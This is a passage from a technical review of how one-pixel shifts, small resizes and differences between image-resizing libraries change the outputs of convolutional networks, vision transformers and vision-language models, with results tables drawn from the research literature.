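Every region therefore gets its own fractional shift and its own weights. If the old picture had black and white stripes one pixel wide, they would stay intact at the two sides, lose half their contrast a quarter of the way across, and turn plain grey in the middle. Fur and woven cloth have some detail nearly this fine. If the software makes the 100-pixel and 101-pixel versions separately from a larger original, the content moves by the same fractions. The middle no longer turns grey, but each pixel in the 101-pixel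 version still combines a slightly different set of original pixels than its counterpart in the 100-pixel version.

After a one-pixel resize, the left side of the object keeps its alignment with the network's subsampling grid, while the right side shifts by almost one pixel. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof about shiftable maps to cases where parts of a picture move by different amounts. The sum over a shiftable map stays the same as long as each feature responds only within a part that moves as a whole. A resize meets this condition only approximately, because the shift grows steadily across the picture.

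Even a perfectly shiftable network could react slightly to a resize. The 101-pixel square covers 10,201 pixels instead of 10,000, so a feature that responds to a texture would have about 2% more of it in view. This test therefore shouldn't require exact invariance, but a 2% change shouldn't turn one confident prediction into another.

Enlarging a photograph by one pixel has much the same measured effect as shifting it. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, both changed about 10% of the more modern networks' answers for large embedded photographs and about 30% for small ones. This difference can't come mainly from the extra pixel being a larger share of a small photograph (1% at 100 pixels, less than 0.5% at 220), because shifts show the same pattern without any enlargement. Gruver and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements of ResNet50 also point to a shared cause for the effects of shifts and enlargements.

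In an embedded-image test, the frame stays at 224 pixels, and the network pads it the same way before and after the resize. If someone instead feeds a 225-pixel picture straight into a network that accepts any size, the fractional shifts occur along with a change in padding and a larger final map, so we can't tell which of them caused a changed answer. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have a related problem. A small resize can change both the pixels and how the model divides the picture into pieces, according to *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) and *Know When to Zoom* (2026).

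### The same resize in different software

Shrinking a photograph to the network's input size is another subsampling step and can cause aliasing before the first layer. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that common libraries resize images differently even when the user selects the same named method.

When Pillow, the current version of the Python library PIL, shrinks a picture, it widens the filter to match the reduction. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, with the default settings of the time, kept the width fixed. Suppose a row of pixels is shrunk to a quarter of its length, so that each new pixel replaces four old ones. Fixed-width bilinear interpolation averages the middle two and ignores the outer two. If the last of the four has value 8 and every other pixel in the row is 0, the new pixel is 0, but moving the bright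 pixel one place to the left changes the result to 4. With the widened filter, the two results are 1.25 and 1.75.

Parmar and colleagues measured the difference between resizing methods on photographs of faces, which they shrank from 1,024 to 299 pixels. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures by the features a classifier computes for them and is zero for identical collections. The FID was 0.64 between Pillow's bicubic and bilinear versions of the photographs, and 4.36 between Pillow's bicubic and PyTorch's bilinear versions. Artificial faces from the generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against real ones when Pillow resized both, so by this measure the choice of library can matter more than whether the faces are real. But FID compares whole collections and doesn't measure how many labels change.

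Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one old pixel for each new one, also gives different results in different programs. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows this with a special 6-by-6 picture. Pillow shrinks it to an entirely black image and OpenCV to an entirely white one, because the two programs round pixel positions differently. On such a picture, changing the rounding rule has the same effect as a small shift before subsampling.

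Users often can't tell which resizing method a model needs. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes that developers seldom describe theirs, and gives an example in which Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, returns different top-five predictions after nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing. PyTorch's *Resize* function can also give different results for a PIL image and a PyTorch tensor, and its documentation warns that this may significantly affect a network's performance. The documentation advises developers to use the same input type in training and deployment.

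*SysNoise* has the most direct figures for classification. The researchers trained copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet with different resizing methods and tested each copy with the others. These are some of the accuracies:

| Resizing in training | Test: Pillow bilinear | Test: Pillow bicubic | Test: OpenCV bilinear | Test: OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 76.51% | 75.35% | 72.09% |
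| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84% | 76.45% | 76.68% | 75.25% |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.82% | 75.47% | 76.08% | 76.09% |
| Random mixture | 76.15% | 76.34% | 76.44% | 75.79% |

For the network trained with Pillow's bilinear method, switching to Pillow's bicubic method made almost no difference, but switching to OpenCV's bilinear method lowered its score by 1.2 percentage points, so the library mattered more than the name of the filter. The network trained on nearest-neighbour pictures scored practically the same with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour and bilinear methods, so OpenCV's bilinear method behaves much like its nearest-neighbour one, as a fixed narrow filter would.

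Smaller networks lost more accuracy. Across 11 resizing methods, MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost 4.02 points on average and 9.31 at most. ResNet50 lost 0.75 on average and 1.69 at most, and the base-size vision transformer lost 0.43 on average and 0.74 at most.

Discrepancies can remain even when one library does all the resizing. Shocher shows that with common resizing rules, halving a picture twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. A service that stores a reduced copy of each photograph and shrinks it again for the classifier may therefore produce different pixels from one that starts with the original. Training with a mixture of resizing methods, as in the table's last row, offers some protection. When the method was chosen at random during training, ResNet50's accuracy stayed between 75.79% and 76.44% for all six methods tested,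 although on Pillow's bilinear pictures it was about 0.4 points lower than that of the network trained only on those.

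## Why training on shifted pictures does not teach general invariance

Varying the resizing method during training made ResNet50 less sensitive to it. Training on shifted pictures should also help with shifts, but Azulay and Weiss note that the networks they tested had already been trained with data augmentation. The PyTorch copy of ResNet50 still changes its answer after about 6% of one-pixel crop shifts.

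### What the training loss rewards

Azulay and Weiss explain this by distinguishing full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in training. Their example of full invariance is a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, which records how strong each wave in the picture is but not where its peaks lie. Such a classifier would give the same output even for a field of random dots, whatever its position.

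A support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares new pictures with stored training examples, can be partially invariant. If its examples include a dog at every position, it will recognise that dog anywhere, but its answers for an unfamiliar pattern may still depend on the pattern's position.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training pictures. With shifted copies included, the usual loss for classifiers is:

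Loss = *−Σᵢ E log pₖ(T(Iᵢ, Δ))*

Here *k* is the correct class of training picture *Iᵢ*, and *E* averages over the shifts used in training. Every term in the loss involves a training picture or a shifted copy of one. Two networks that give the same outputs for these pictures have the same loss, even if one is fully invariant and the other gives erratic answers for all other pictures. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) describes augmentation as changing the data distribution rather than the model. For example, if the original pictures show upright rectangles, adding rotated copies puts tilted rectangles in the data set but doesn't change the network's design.

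The loss doesn't even require equal outputs for two shifted copies of a training picture. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 in both copies, and another gives it 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The loss adds the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it depends only on their product, which is 0.36 for both networks. But the second network may well classify the two copies differently, because another class can have a probability of up to 0.6 in the second copy.

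A network could still learn to be invariant if it saw enough shifted examples and invariance were the easiest way to fit them. Azulay and Weiss estimate that complete invariance to shifts would take 3,600 versions of each training picture (1,024 with the corrected subsampling factor of 32), unless the network's design let it generalise from fewer. Including different sizes and angles would multiply that number.

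### How photographers frame their subjects

The photographs themselves might supply this variety if objects appeared equally often at all positions and sizes. To check, Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" class. They recorded the midpoint between the eyes, which shows where the face is, and the distance between them, which shows how large it is. The midpoints and distances were both far from evenly distributed.

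The extended test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the rectangles that annotators had drawn around objects. Each rectangle's centre gave the object's position, and the rectangle's height gave its size. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected from an even spread, showed strong bias in more than 900 classes. For each of these, the probability of such an uneven result by chance was below one in ten billion.

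Azulay and Weiss call this photographers' bias. ImageNet's test photographs share it, so a network can score well without handling unusual positions or sizes. A tiny probability shows that the bias is real but doesn't measure how large it is. The bias also doesn't fully explain one-pixel failures. Terriers scattered over a few dozen pixels around the centre would cover every alignment with a 32-pixel subsampling grid, but the photographs don't show the same dog at many different alignments, and random crops provide only some of these. The bias better explains why networks have trouble with objects at unusual sizes or far from their usual positions.

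### Typical and unusual pictures

If networks learn only partial invariance, they should be most stable on pictures that resemble their training pictures. Azulay and Weiss tested this by measuring how similar each test picture was to its ten most similar training pictures. The probability that a one-pixel change altered the network's top prediction was close to zero for the test pictures with the highest similarity, and rose to about 0.3 as similarity fell.

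Unusual pictures are also harder to classify, so near ties between classes could produce the same pattern. According to Azulay and Weiss, however, similarity to the training pictures seems to predict sensitivity better than the network's confidence does. This suggests that typicality affects sensitivity beyond its effect on confidence, although the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

The embedded-image tests are also consistent with partial invariance. After a one-pixel shift, the more modern networks changed about 10% of their answers for photographs near 220 pixels, the familiar size, and about 30% for photographs near 100 pixels. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because a one-pixel shift is also more than twice as large relative to the smaller photograph.

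Accuracy also fell, to below half, when Azulay and Weiss halved the size of the photographs and placed them at random positions. Three people tested on 200 pictures did as well as before. In another test, adding random noise to a photograph before cropping it made the networks' answer change more often after a one-pixel shift, even though the noise moved with the picture.

### Training with more shifts

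Azulay and Weiss also tested augmentation on CIFAR-10. According to Chaman and Dokmanić's summary, training on shifted copies improved invariance for the kinds of patterns seen in training, but the gain was smaller for pictures that differed substantially from the training pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues trained their networks with added random shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and rotations of up to 30 degrees. They then searched for the shift and rotation that most disrupted the classification of each test picture. "Standard" training in the table already includes random crops.

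| Data set and training | Unaltered | Random shift and rotation | Worst shift and rotation | Worst shift only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% |
| CIFAR-10, with shifts and rotations | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% | 79.01% |
| ImageNet, no random crops | 70.81% | 59.09% | 16.52% | 45.17% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 60.42% |
| ImageNet, with shifts and rotations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% | 45.72% |

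The extra training raised worst-case accuracy by 56 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.5 points on ImageNet, where accuracy under the worst shift alone fell by almost 15 points. The ImageNet network also became more accurate on randomly shifted and rotated pictures than on unaltered ones, apparently because it had adapted to the altered pictures at the expense of ordinary photographs.

Augmentation did help on ImageNet. The random crops in standard training raised accuracy under the worst shift from 45% to 60%. When Engstrom and colleagues used a black margin to keep the whole photograph in view, their extra augmentation raised this accuracy from 28.03% to 45.33%.

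They also tried ten random alterations of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised ImageNet accuracy under the worst combination of shift and rotation to 52.76%, so training could do more than ordinary augmentation had achieved. But accuracy under the worst shift alone was 61.18%, barely above the standard network's 60.42%, so almost all the improvement was in handling rotation. The search grid was also too coarse to show the effect of a one-pixel shift.

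### Upside-down pictures

Chaman and Dokmanić tested learned invariance on unfamiliar pictures by turning CIFAR-10's test pictures upside down. They trained a ResNet-18 on randomly shifted copies of upright pictures and measured the consistency of its predictions under cyclic shifts of up to three pixels. They compared it with two networks trained without shifted copies, one that blurs its feature maps before subsampling and one whose subsampling method guarantees invariance to cyclic shifts.

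| Network | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shifted copies | 97.84% | 84.94% | 94.22% | 44.97% |
| Blur before subsampling | 98.19% | 89.21% | 94.28% | 46.21% |
| Guaranteed invariance | 100% | 100% | 93.97% | 44.79% |

A standard ResNet-18 trained without shifts was 90.88% consistent on upright pictures. Training on shifts therefore removed about three quarters of the inconsistent predictions on upright pictures, but the trained network was inconsistent seven times as often on upside-down ones. Chaman and Dokmanić also erased square patches from the test pictures. Larger patches made the augmented and blurred networks less consistent, while the network with guaranteed invariance stayed at 100%.

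Turning a picture upside down makes the object harder to recognise, though it doesn't make a shift harder to ignore. All three networks lost about half their accuracy on the upside-down pictures, and less certain answers change more easily. Consistency fell by 13 points for the augmented network but also by nine for the blurred one, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with how augmentation works. Chaman and Dokmanić don't report how an ordinary network without shift training did on these pictures, so the test can't show how much of augmentation's benefit survived. It does show that high consistency on familiar pictures didn't guarantee the same consistency on unfamiliar ones.

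### Can networks transfer invariance to other classes?

Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 on handwritten letters, showing T to Z only in the upper right quarter of the canvas and A to S only in the rest. The network had seen letters everywhere, but it recognised each one accurately only where it had been trained on that letter. In a variant, some letters appeared over the whole canvas while others stayed in one quarter. The network still didn't become fully invariant for the restricted letters.

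Training on shifted pictures taught more general invariance when every training class appeared at every position. Biscione and Bowers scored how similar a network's internal responses to an object were when the object appeared in different places. A score of 1 meant identical responses, and 0 meant responses as different as those to two different objects. Before training, the score was almost always below 0.2. After training on one fully shifted data set, networks scored 0.83 on average for objects from other data sets, so they had learned something about position that applied beyond the training objects.

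Further training could damage a network's ability to recognise objects in different positions. Networks that had learned to recognise rendered 3D objects all over the canvas had an accuracy of at least 95%. After more training with the same kinds of objects in a single place, their average accuracy over the whole canvas was 79.56%.

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) found a similar limit with rotated digits. They trained networks on nine digits at eight angles and on the tenth at all of those angles except upright. A convolutional network, a vision transformer and a network without convolutions all did much worse on the upright digits left out of training than on ordinary test pictures. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the training set didn't help.

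Using more closely spaced angles did help. Perin and Deny's theory suggests this is because a network can fill in a missing view if other views of the same object are close enough and the classes are far enough apart. The network is filling a gap between familiar examples, not applying a rule about rotation learned from the other digits.

ImageNet training applies random crops to every class, so networks don't face such a sharp division between classes. But classes with few examples can still be a problem. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found that networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones, even when training compensated for the difference in class size.

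### Evidence that augmentation works

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, objects that Azulay and Weiss changed more than position. They shrank photographs and added surroundings their networks had not seen in training. To avoid this, Gunasekar placed 32-pixel CIFAR pictures on a plain 48-pixel canvas in both training and testing, and enlarged the canvas to 224 pixels for the network. The training pictures were centred, apart from any random crops. The test pictures appeared at all 289 possible positions, with nothing cut off.

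| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at best position | Accuracy at worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Usual normalisation layers, no augmentation | 90.85% | 81.82% |
| Different normalisation layers, no augmentation | 91.48% | 87.97% |
| Different normalisation layers, crops of up to four pixels and mirror images | 95.96% | 95.63% |

Training with crops of up to four pixels made accuracy almost the same at every position, even eight pixels from the centre in both directions. For convolutional networks, one-pixel crops were nearly enough. A transformer and a network without convolutions needed more varied augmentation, including altered, partly erased and blended pictures, but with it they also became robust to most of the shifts. On a data set of 64-pixel pictures, these two networks began to lose accuracy under the largest shifts, while the convolutional networks did not.

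This is strong evidence that augmentation can prevent a loss of average accuracy, even for shifts larger than those in training, but it doesn't show that each picture keeps its label. In the table's last row, the network misclassified 4.04% of pictures at the best position and 4.37% at the worst. If it misclassified no picture at both positions, the labels would differ for 8.41% of pictures. Gunasekar deliberately measured generalisation rather than strict invariance, and notes that a network could pass this test by learning a separate cat detector for every position.

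The experiment also doesn't test one-pixel shifts at the network's input. Enlarging the canvas from 48 to 224 pixels turns a one-pixel shift on the canvas into a shift of about 4.7 input pixels. It also smooths the picture, leaving less fine detail to cause aliasing. In addition, Gunasekar removed the stride from ResNet-18's first layer. The training crops shifted each picture by up to four pixels in each direction, which allows 81 positions, or 162 versions with mirror images. Over 1,600 training passes, the network saw each version about ten times on average. ImageNet training covers a much smaller share of the possible crops.

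Gunasekar's objection to unfamiliar surroundings applies to the framed tests, not to crop shifts of ordinary photographs.

### Relative stability to smooth deformations

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, make a related objection. They say that earlier tests used pictures unlike those in training or cut part of the picture off. Their own test stretches a picture smoothly, like a rubber sheet with fixed edges, so that points near the centre typically move about one pixel. They compare the effect on the network's output with that of random noise:

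*R = ⟨|f(deformed picture) − f(picture)|²⟩ / ⟨|f(noisy picture) − f(picture)|²⟩*

Here *f* is the network's output, and the brackets stand for a median or mean over test pictures and random changes. The noise is scaled to change pixel values as much as the deformation typically does. Because *R* uses squared distances, a value of 0.04 means the deformation changes the output about one fifth as much as the noise does.

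Before training, *R* was close to 1 for the modern networks tested. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1, even though standard augmentation made only a mild difference. Across 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, test error was closely related to *R* and was roughly *0.2√R*, so an *R* of 0.04 corresponded to an error of about 4%. Training does seem to make networks less sensitive to smooth deformations than to random changes of the same size.

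*R*, a network's sensitivity to deformations divided by its sensitivity to noise, can fall even when the network becomes more sensitive to deformations. Petrini and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise always grew with the number of training pictures, while sensitivity to deformations rose or fell depending on the network and data set. If sensitivity to deformations doubled while sensitivity to noise grew twentyfold, *R* would fall to a tenth of its former value, yet one-pixel shifts could change the output more than before.

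Petrini and colleagues' main results use medians, which describe a typical picture and can miss large changes in a minority. For example, all of ResNet50's label changes under one-pixel crop shifts occur in about one picture in seven. They report that their conclusions also hold for means, but even a low mean relative to noise doesn't rule out occasional label changes. Their deformations also keep the edges fixed, so they don't include moving the whole picture by one pixel.

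### How far does learned invariance extend?

Researchers disagree about how well learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar pictures. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that invariance to rotation learned through augmentation "mildly generalizes" to unfamiliar data. Networks with rotation invariance partly built in did better, but the advantage was small compared with the difference between augmented and untrained networks. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) tested small two-layer networks that had learned an invariance from handwritten digits, and found that they kept it fairly well even on random noise.

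*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that augmented networks classified transformed pictures accurately and gave moderately stable probabilities, but the scores from which they computed those probabilities were not stable. Learned invariance can therefore look strong or weak depending on which output a researcher measures. *SEIS* (2026) measured invariance inside ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and found that augmentation with shifts, rotations and similar changes raised the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41.

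A mathematical result seems at first to contradict the argument from the loss. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that if infinitely many, infinitely wide networks are each trained on all transformed copies of their data, their average output is equivariant for every input, even inputs unlike any training picture. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width, under certain conditions on their design and starting weights.

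The two arguments are compatible because the proof concerns the average output of many networks, and individual networks need not be equivariant. Neither the random starting weights nor the augmented training set is biased toward any position, so the networks' different errors on unfamiliar pictures cancel out in the average. The proof also requires transformations that can be undone and combined without leaving the set. Cyclic shifts meet this condition, but crop shifts don't, because they discard pixels. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a single classifier trained on random crops will be equivariant.

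None of these studies measures how often a one-pixel shift changes the label of an unfamiliar photograph after different amounts of training. Gunasekar suggests that very large data sets might make a network robust regardless of its design, so models trained on billions of pictures are the natural ones to test.

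## Vision transformers, large pretrained encoders and vision-language models

Most models trained on billions of pictures are vision transformers, which respond to a one-pixel shift for partly different reasons than convolutional networks do. Their results therefore reflect their architecture as well as the amount of training data.

### How a one-pixel shift affects a transformer

A plain vision transformer subsamples only once, when it cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a token. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, calls the position of this grid relative to the picture its phase. Patches 16 pixels on a side give 256 possible phases, fewer than the 1,024 alignments of a convolutional network that halves the resolution of its feature maps five times. But a one-pixel shift always changes the phase, so a dog's eye six pixels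 wide may lie inside one patch before the shift and straddle two after it.

This step doesn't have to lose information in a base-size transformer, where the 768 numbers in a patch become a token of 768 numbers. Small versions, with 384 numbers per token, can't preserve every pixel. But even in the base-size model, a shift changes how the scene is divided among the tokens, and the later layers would have to treat all 256 possible divisions as equivalent. Blurring the picture first would make the divisions more alike, but Michaeli and Soudry point out that a blur strong enough for a stride of 16 would remove most of the fine detail.

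Ercan measured how much the position of the patch grid matters for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, when it labels every pixel of a street scene. Ercan ran each picture through the network four times, with the grid unmoved or moved by half a patch horizontally, vertically or in both directions. Averaging the four outputs raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 52.90% to 53.53%. Four ordinary whole-pixel shifts, which also move the picture relative to the grid, gave 53.22%. These gains are small, but an average over many pixels can hide changes at particular places.

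The second source of sensitivity is the position code, which the network needs because attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens. In the original design, the network learns a list of numbers for each cell of the grid and adds it to that cell's token. The same patch therefore produces a different token when it moves to the next cell, so even a shift by exactly one patch can change the output. Relative codes avoid this problem for whole-patch shifts because they depend only on the distance between two tokens. They don't help with a one-pixel shift, which changes the contents of the patches.

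*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) shows how much some models depend on these codes. The researchers mirrored the horizontal position codes inside the image encoders of several models and left every pixel in place. The models then answered 84.3% to 93.2% of questions about left and right as they would for a mirrored picture. In a subset of the questions, the change altered only 4.4% to 7.8% of answers about up and down.

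Attention is the third source. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. With these lists stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* as the length of a query or key, the output is:

Attention = *softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V*

The product *QKᵀ* contains a score for every pair of tokens. For each token, softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to give weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values, weighted accordingly. If a cyclic shift moves the picture by exactly one patch and there are no position codes, the same scores appear in a different order and attention is equivariant. A one-pixel shift changes the scores themselves, and exponentiation magnifies the differences.

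Azulay and Weiss's blurred bright pixel can illustrate this. After subsampling, it became 0 4 4 0 at one position and 1 6 1 0 at the next. Suppose each set of four numbers gives both the scores and the values of four tokens.

| Scores and values | Attention weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 4 4 0 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 1 6 1 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01, 0.00 | 5.9 |

Both rows add up to 8, so their plain averages would be the same. With softmax, the weight moves from two tokens to one, and the result rises by half.

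### Transformers trained only on ImageNet

Michaeli and Soudry first tested two sizes of unmodified XCiT, a transformer that makes its tokens with a short stack of strided convolutions instead of cutting the image into patches in one step. Each worst-case search covered 169 cyclic shifts, either in whole-pixel steps up to six pixels in each direction or in half-pixel steps up to three.

| Network | Accuracy | Label changed, random whole-pixel shift | Label changed, random half-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift |
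|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

The worst whole-pixel shift makes XCiT-Nano misclassify more than a quarter of the pictures it had classified correctly. For both networks, the half-pixel search causes nearly as many errors, though it covers only half the distance.

XCiT-Small is about as accurate as the ConvNeXt-T that Michaeli and colleagues tested in 2023, but less stable. It lost 11.1 points of accuracy under the worst shift of up to six pixels, while ConvNeXt-T lost 5.5 points when shifts of up to 31 pixels were allowed. The comparison favours ConvNeXt-T because its filters wrapped around the image edges to match the cyclic shifts, while the unmodified XCiT pads its borders with zeros.

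XCiT's main layers use cross-covariance attention, which compares features over the whole image instead of comparing positions. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this operation is equivariant even to fractional shifts. Softmax over positions therefore can't explain most of XCiT's instability, and the likely causes are the strided convolutions, position codes, normalisation layers and non-linear functions.

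The larger network wasn't more stable on every data set. After further training on CIFAR-100, XCiT-Small's predicted label stayed the same under 87.4% of whole-pixel shifts and XCiT-Nano's under 89.4%, although XCiT-Small was slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, both networks' labels stayed the same at least 98% of the time.

Michaeli and Soudry also compared XCiT-Small with a plain base-size vision transformer and two other designs, Swin and CvT, that borrow features from convolutional networks. Under crop shifts of up to six pixels, the plain transformer's accuracy fell the most. Under bilinear shifts of up to one pixel, it did better than the unmodified versions of the other three, which Michaeli and Soudry call surprising. The two tests differ in both shift distance and blur, so they don't show which difference explains the reversal.

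### DINOv2 and OpenCLIP

Shifman and Weiss also ran their crop-shift tests on two encoders trained on far larger collections, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP was trained to match two billion pictures with their captions. The table shows how often a one-pixel shift changed the label or the most similar picture retrieved, with two convolutional networks for comparison.

| Network | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
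|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 5.50% | 13.55% | 24.04% | 53.67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 2.08% | 5.65% | 13.67% | 34.42% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 5.56% | 14.63% | 18.02% | 42.99% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 2.40% | 6.55% | 15.23% | 37.58% |

According to the paper's abstract, a one-pixel translation can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test pictures. This figure comes from the last column, which gives the share of pictures for which at least one one-pixel shift changes the nearest neighbour (38% with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP). At least one such shift changes the label for only 6.6% of pictures with DINOv2 and 14.6% with OpenCLIP, and a randomly chosen shift changes it 2.4% and 5.6% of the time, so the 40% is not the rate at which these models misidentify shifted pictures.

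The retrieval figure also varies with the data set. On Places365, which consists of scenes, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour for 25% of pictures.

Shifman and Weiss plot DINOv2's probability for the correct class as the crop moves across photographs of a black widow spider, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier. The probability repeatedly rises and falls, which they attribute to the grid of non-overlapping patches. We can't tell from a few selected photographs how general this pattern is, but it resembles the regular bands that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

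Shifman and Weiss quote CLIP's developers as arguing that large-scale pretraining promotes more robust systems. Transformers do seem to benefit from it. With a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, the worst one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour for 63% of pictures, far more than with DINOv2. The two models also differ in their training method, so the amount of data may not account for the whole improvement.

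But ConvNeXt-L, trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, is at least as stable as both large encoders on all four measures. Its lead over DINOv2 is narrow and could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 pictures. Shifman and Weiss assigned OpenCLIP's labels from those of similar pictures instead of using a trained last layer, and its many label changes may partly reflect its lower accuracy. But its retrieval results, which don't depend on predicted labels, are also worse than ConvNeXt-L's. More data may make transformers more stable, but it hasn't made them invariant or given them an advantage over a good convolutional network.

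### Position signals in the DINO models

In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested whether an encoder's tokens reveal where in the picture they came from. They used 100 microscope pictures of materials that look much the same everywhere, so that the scene would give few clues to position. For each picture, they fitted a linear readout to about 2.5% of the tokens to predict horizontal and vertical position, then tested it on the rest. They scored the readout by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position.

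| Encoder | Training | Position codes | R², microscope pictures | R², random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Unlabelled pictures | Learned | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small | Unlabelled pictures | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, base | Pictures with captions | Learned | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer, base | ImageNet labels | Learned | 0.07 | −0.05 |

The high score for DINOv3 is unexpected because its rotary position codes are relative. They rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so they affect each attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. But unlike DINOv2, which adds its codes once at the start, DINOv3 applies them in every layer, which is probably why its position signal grows from layer to layer.

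In a separate experiment, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each token's coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with rotary and learned position codes but failed with ALiBi codes, which lower the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

The position signal causes practical problems when a picture has no natural top, bottom or centre. Pawlowsky and colleagues used a few labelled pixels to train a small classifier on DINOv2's features to identify the materials in pictures of battery electrodes. The classifier missed some materials in the centre or at the bottom, apparently because it had learned their position instead of their appearance. On an ordinary photograph, DINOv2 gave much the same result as a version retrained with ALiBi codes.

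Position signals and one-pixel instability seem largely separate. A signal that rises steadily across a 224-pixel image changes by less than half a percent of its range over one pixel. CLIP has little of this signal, but Shifman and Weiss found that the predicted label changes more often with OpenCLIP, which uses the same training method, than with DINOv2.

### Questions about shifted pictures

A vision-language model feeds the tokens from an image encoder into a language model, which generates the answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested such models on 27 altered versions of each picture. Eight of these were cyclic shifts of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right. The others added or cropped a border, scaled or rotated the picture slightly, or printed distracting text on it.

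The pictures came from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two pictures for which the correct answers differ, so a model can't succeed by using the question alone. The table gives the results for the shifts.

| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
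| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both since superseded, on only the first 560 pictures. As with ResNet50, the changes are concentrated on certain pictures. GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of the shifts but on only 19% of the pictures, so on average its answer changed for about three of an affected picture's eight shifts.

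LLaVA-1.5's rate may be low because the model shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, not because it is the most robust. At that size, a four-pixel shift of a 1,024-pixel picture moves the model's input by only about 1.3 pixels. The rate also depends on the kind of question. On another benchmark, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of pictures with counting questions but only 14% of those with questions about the overall scene.

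Across all 27 alterations, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 93% of pictures. That figure is weak evidence about shifts, because the printed text alone affected 92%. None of these rates apply to one-pixel shifts, because the smallest shift in the main test was four pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues show one example with a two-pixel shift, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer from yes to no when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Its probabilities at different positions ranged from far below 50% to far above it.

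Answers that never changed under visual alterations were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly overall, and 88% of those with stable answers. The stable cases made up 71% of the total, so accuracy on the rest must have been about 56%. Many of the questions can only be answered yes or no, so this isn't far above chance.

Stability correlates closely with the model's confidence (a correlation of 0.76), but it can also be measured on a different model. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct. They could identify 40% of its correct answers with 92% precision, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

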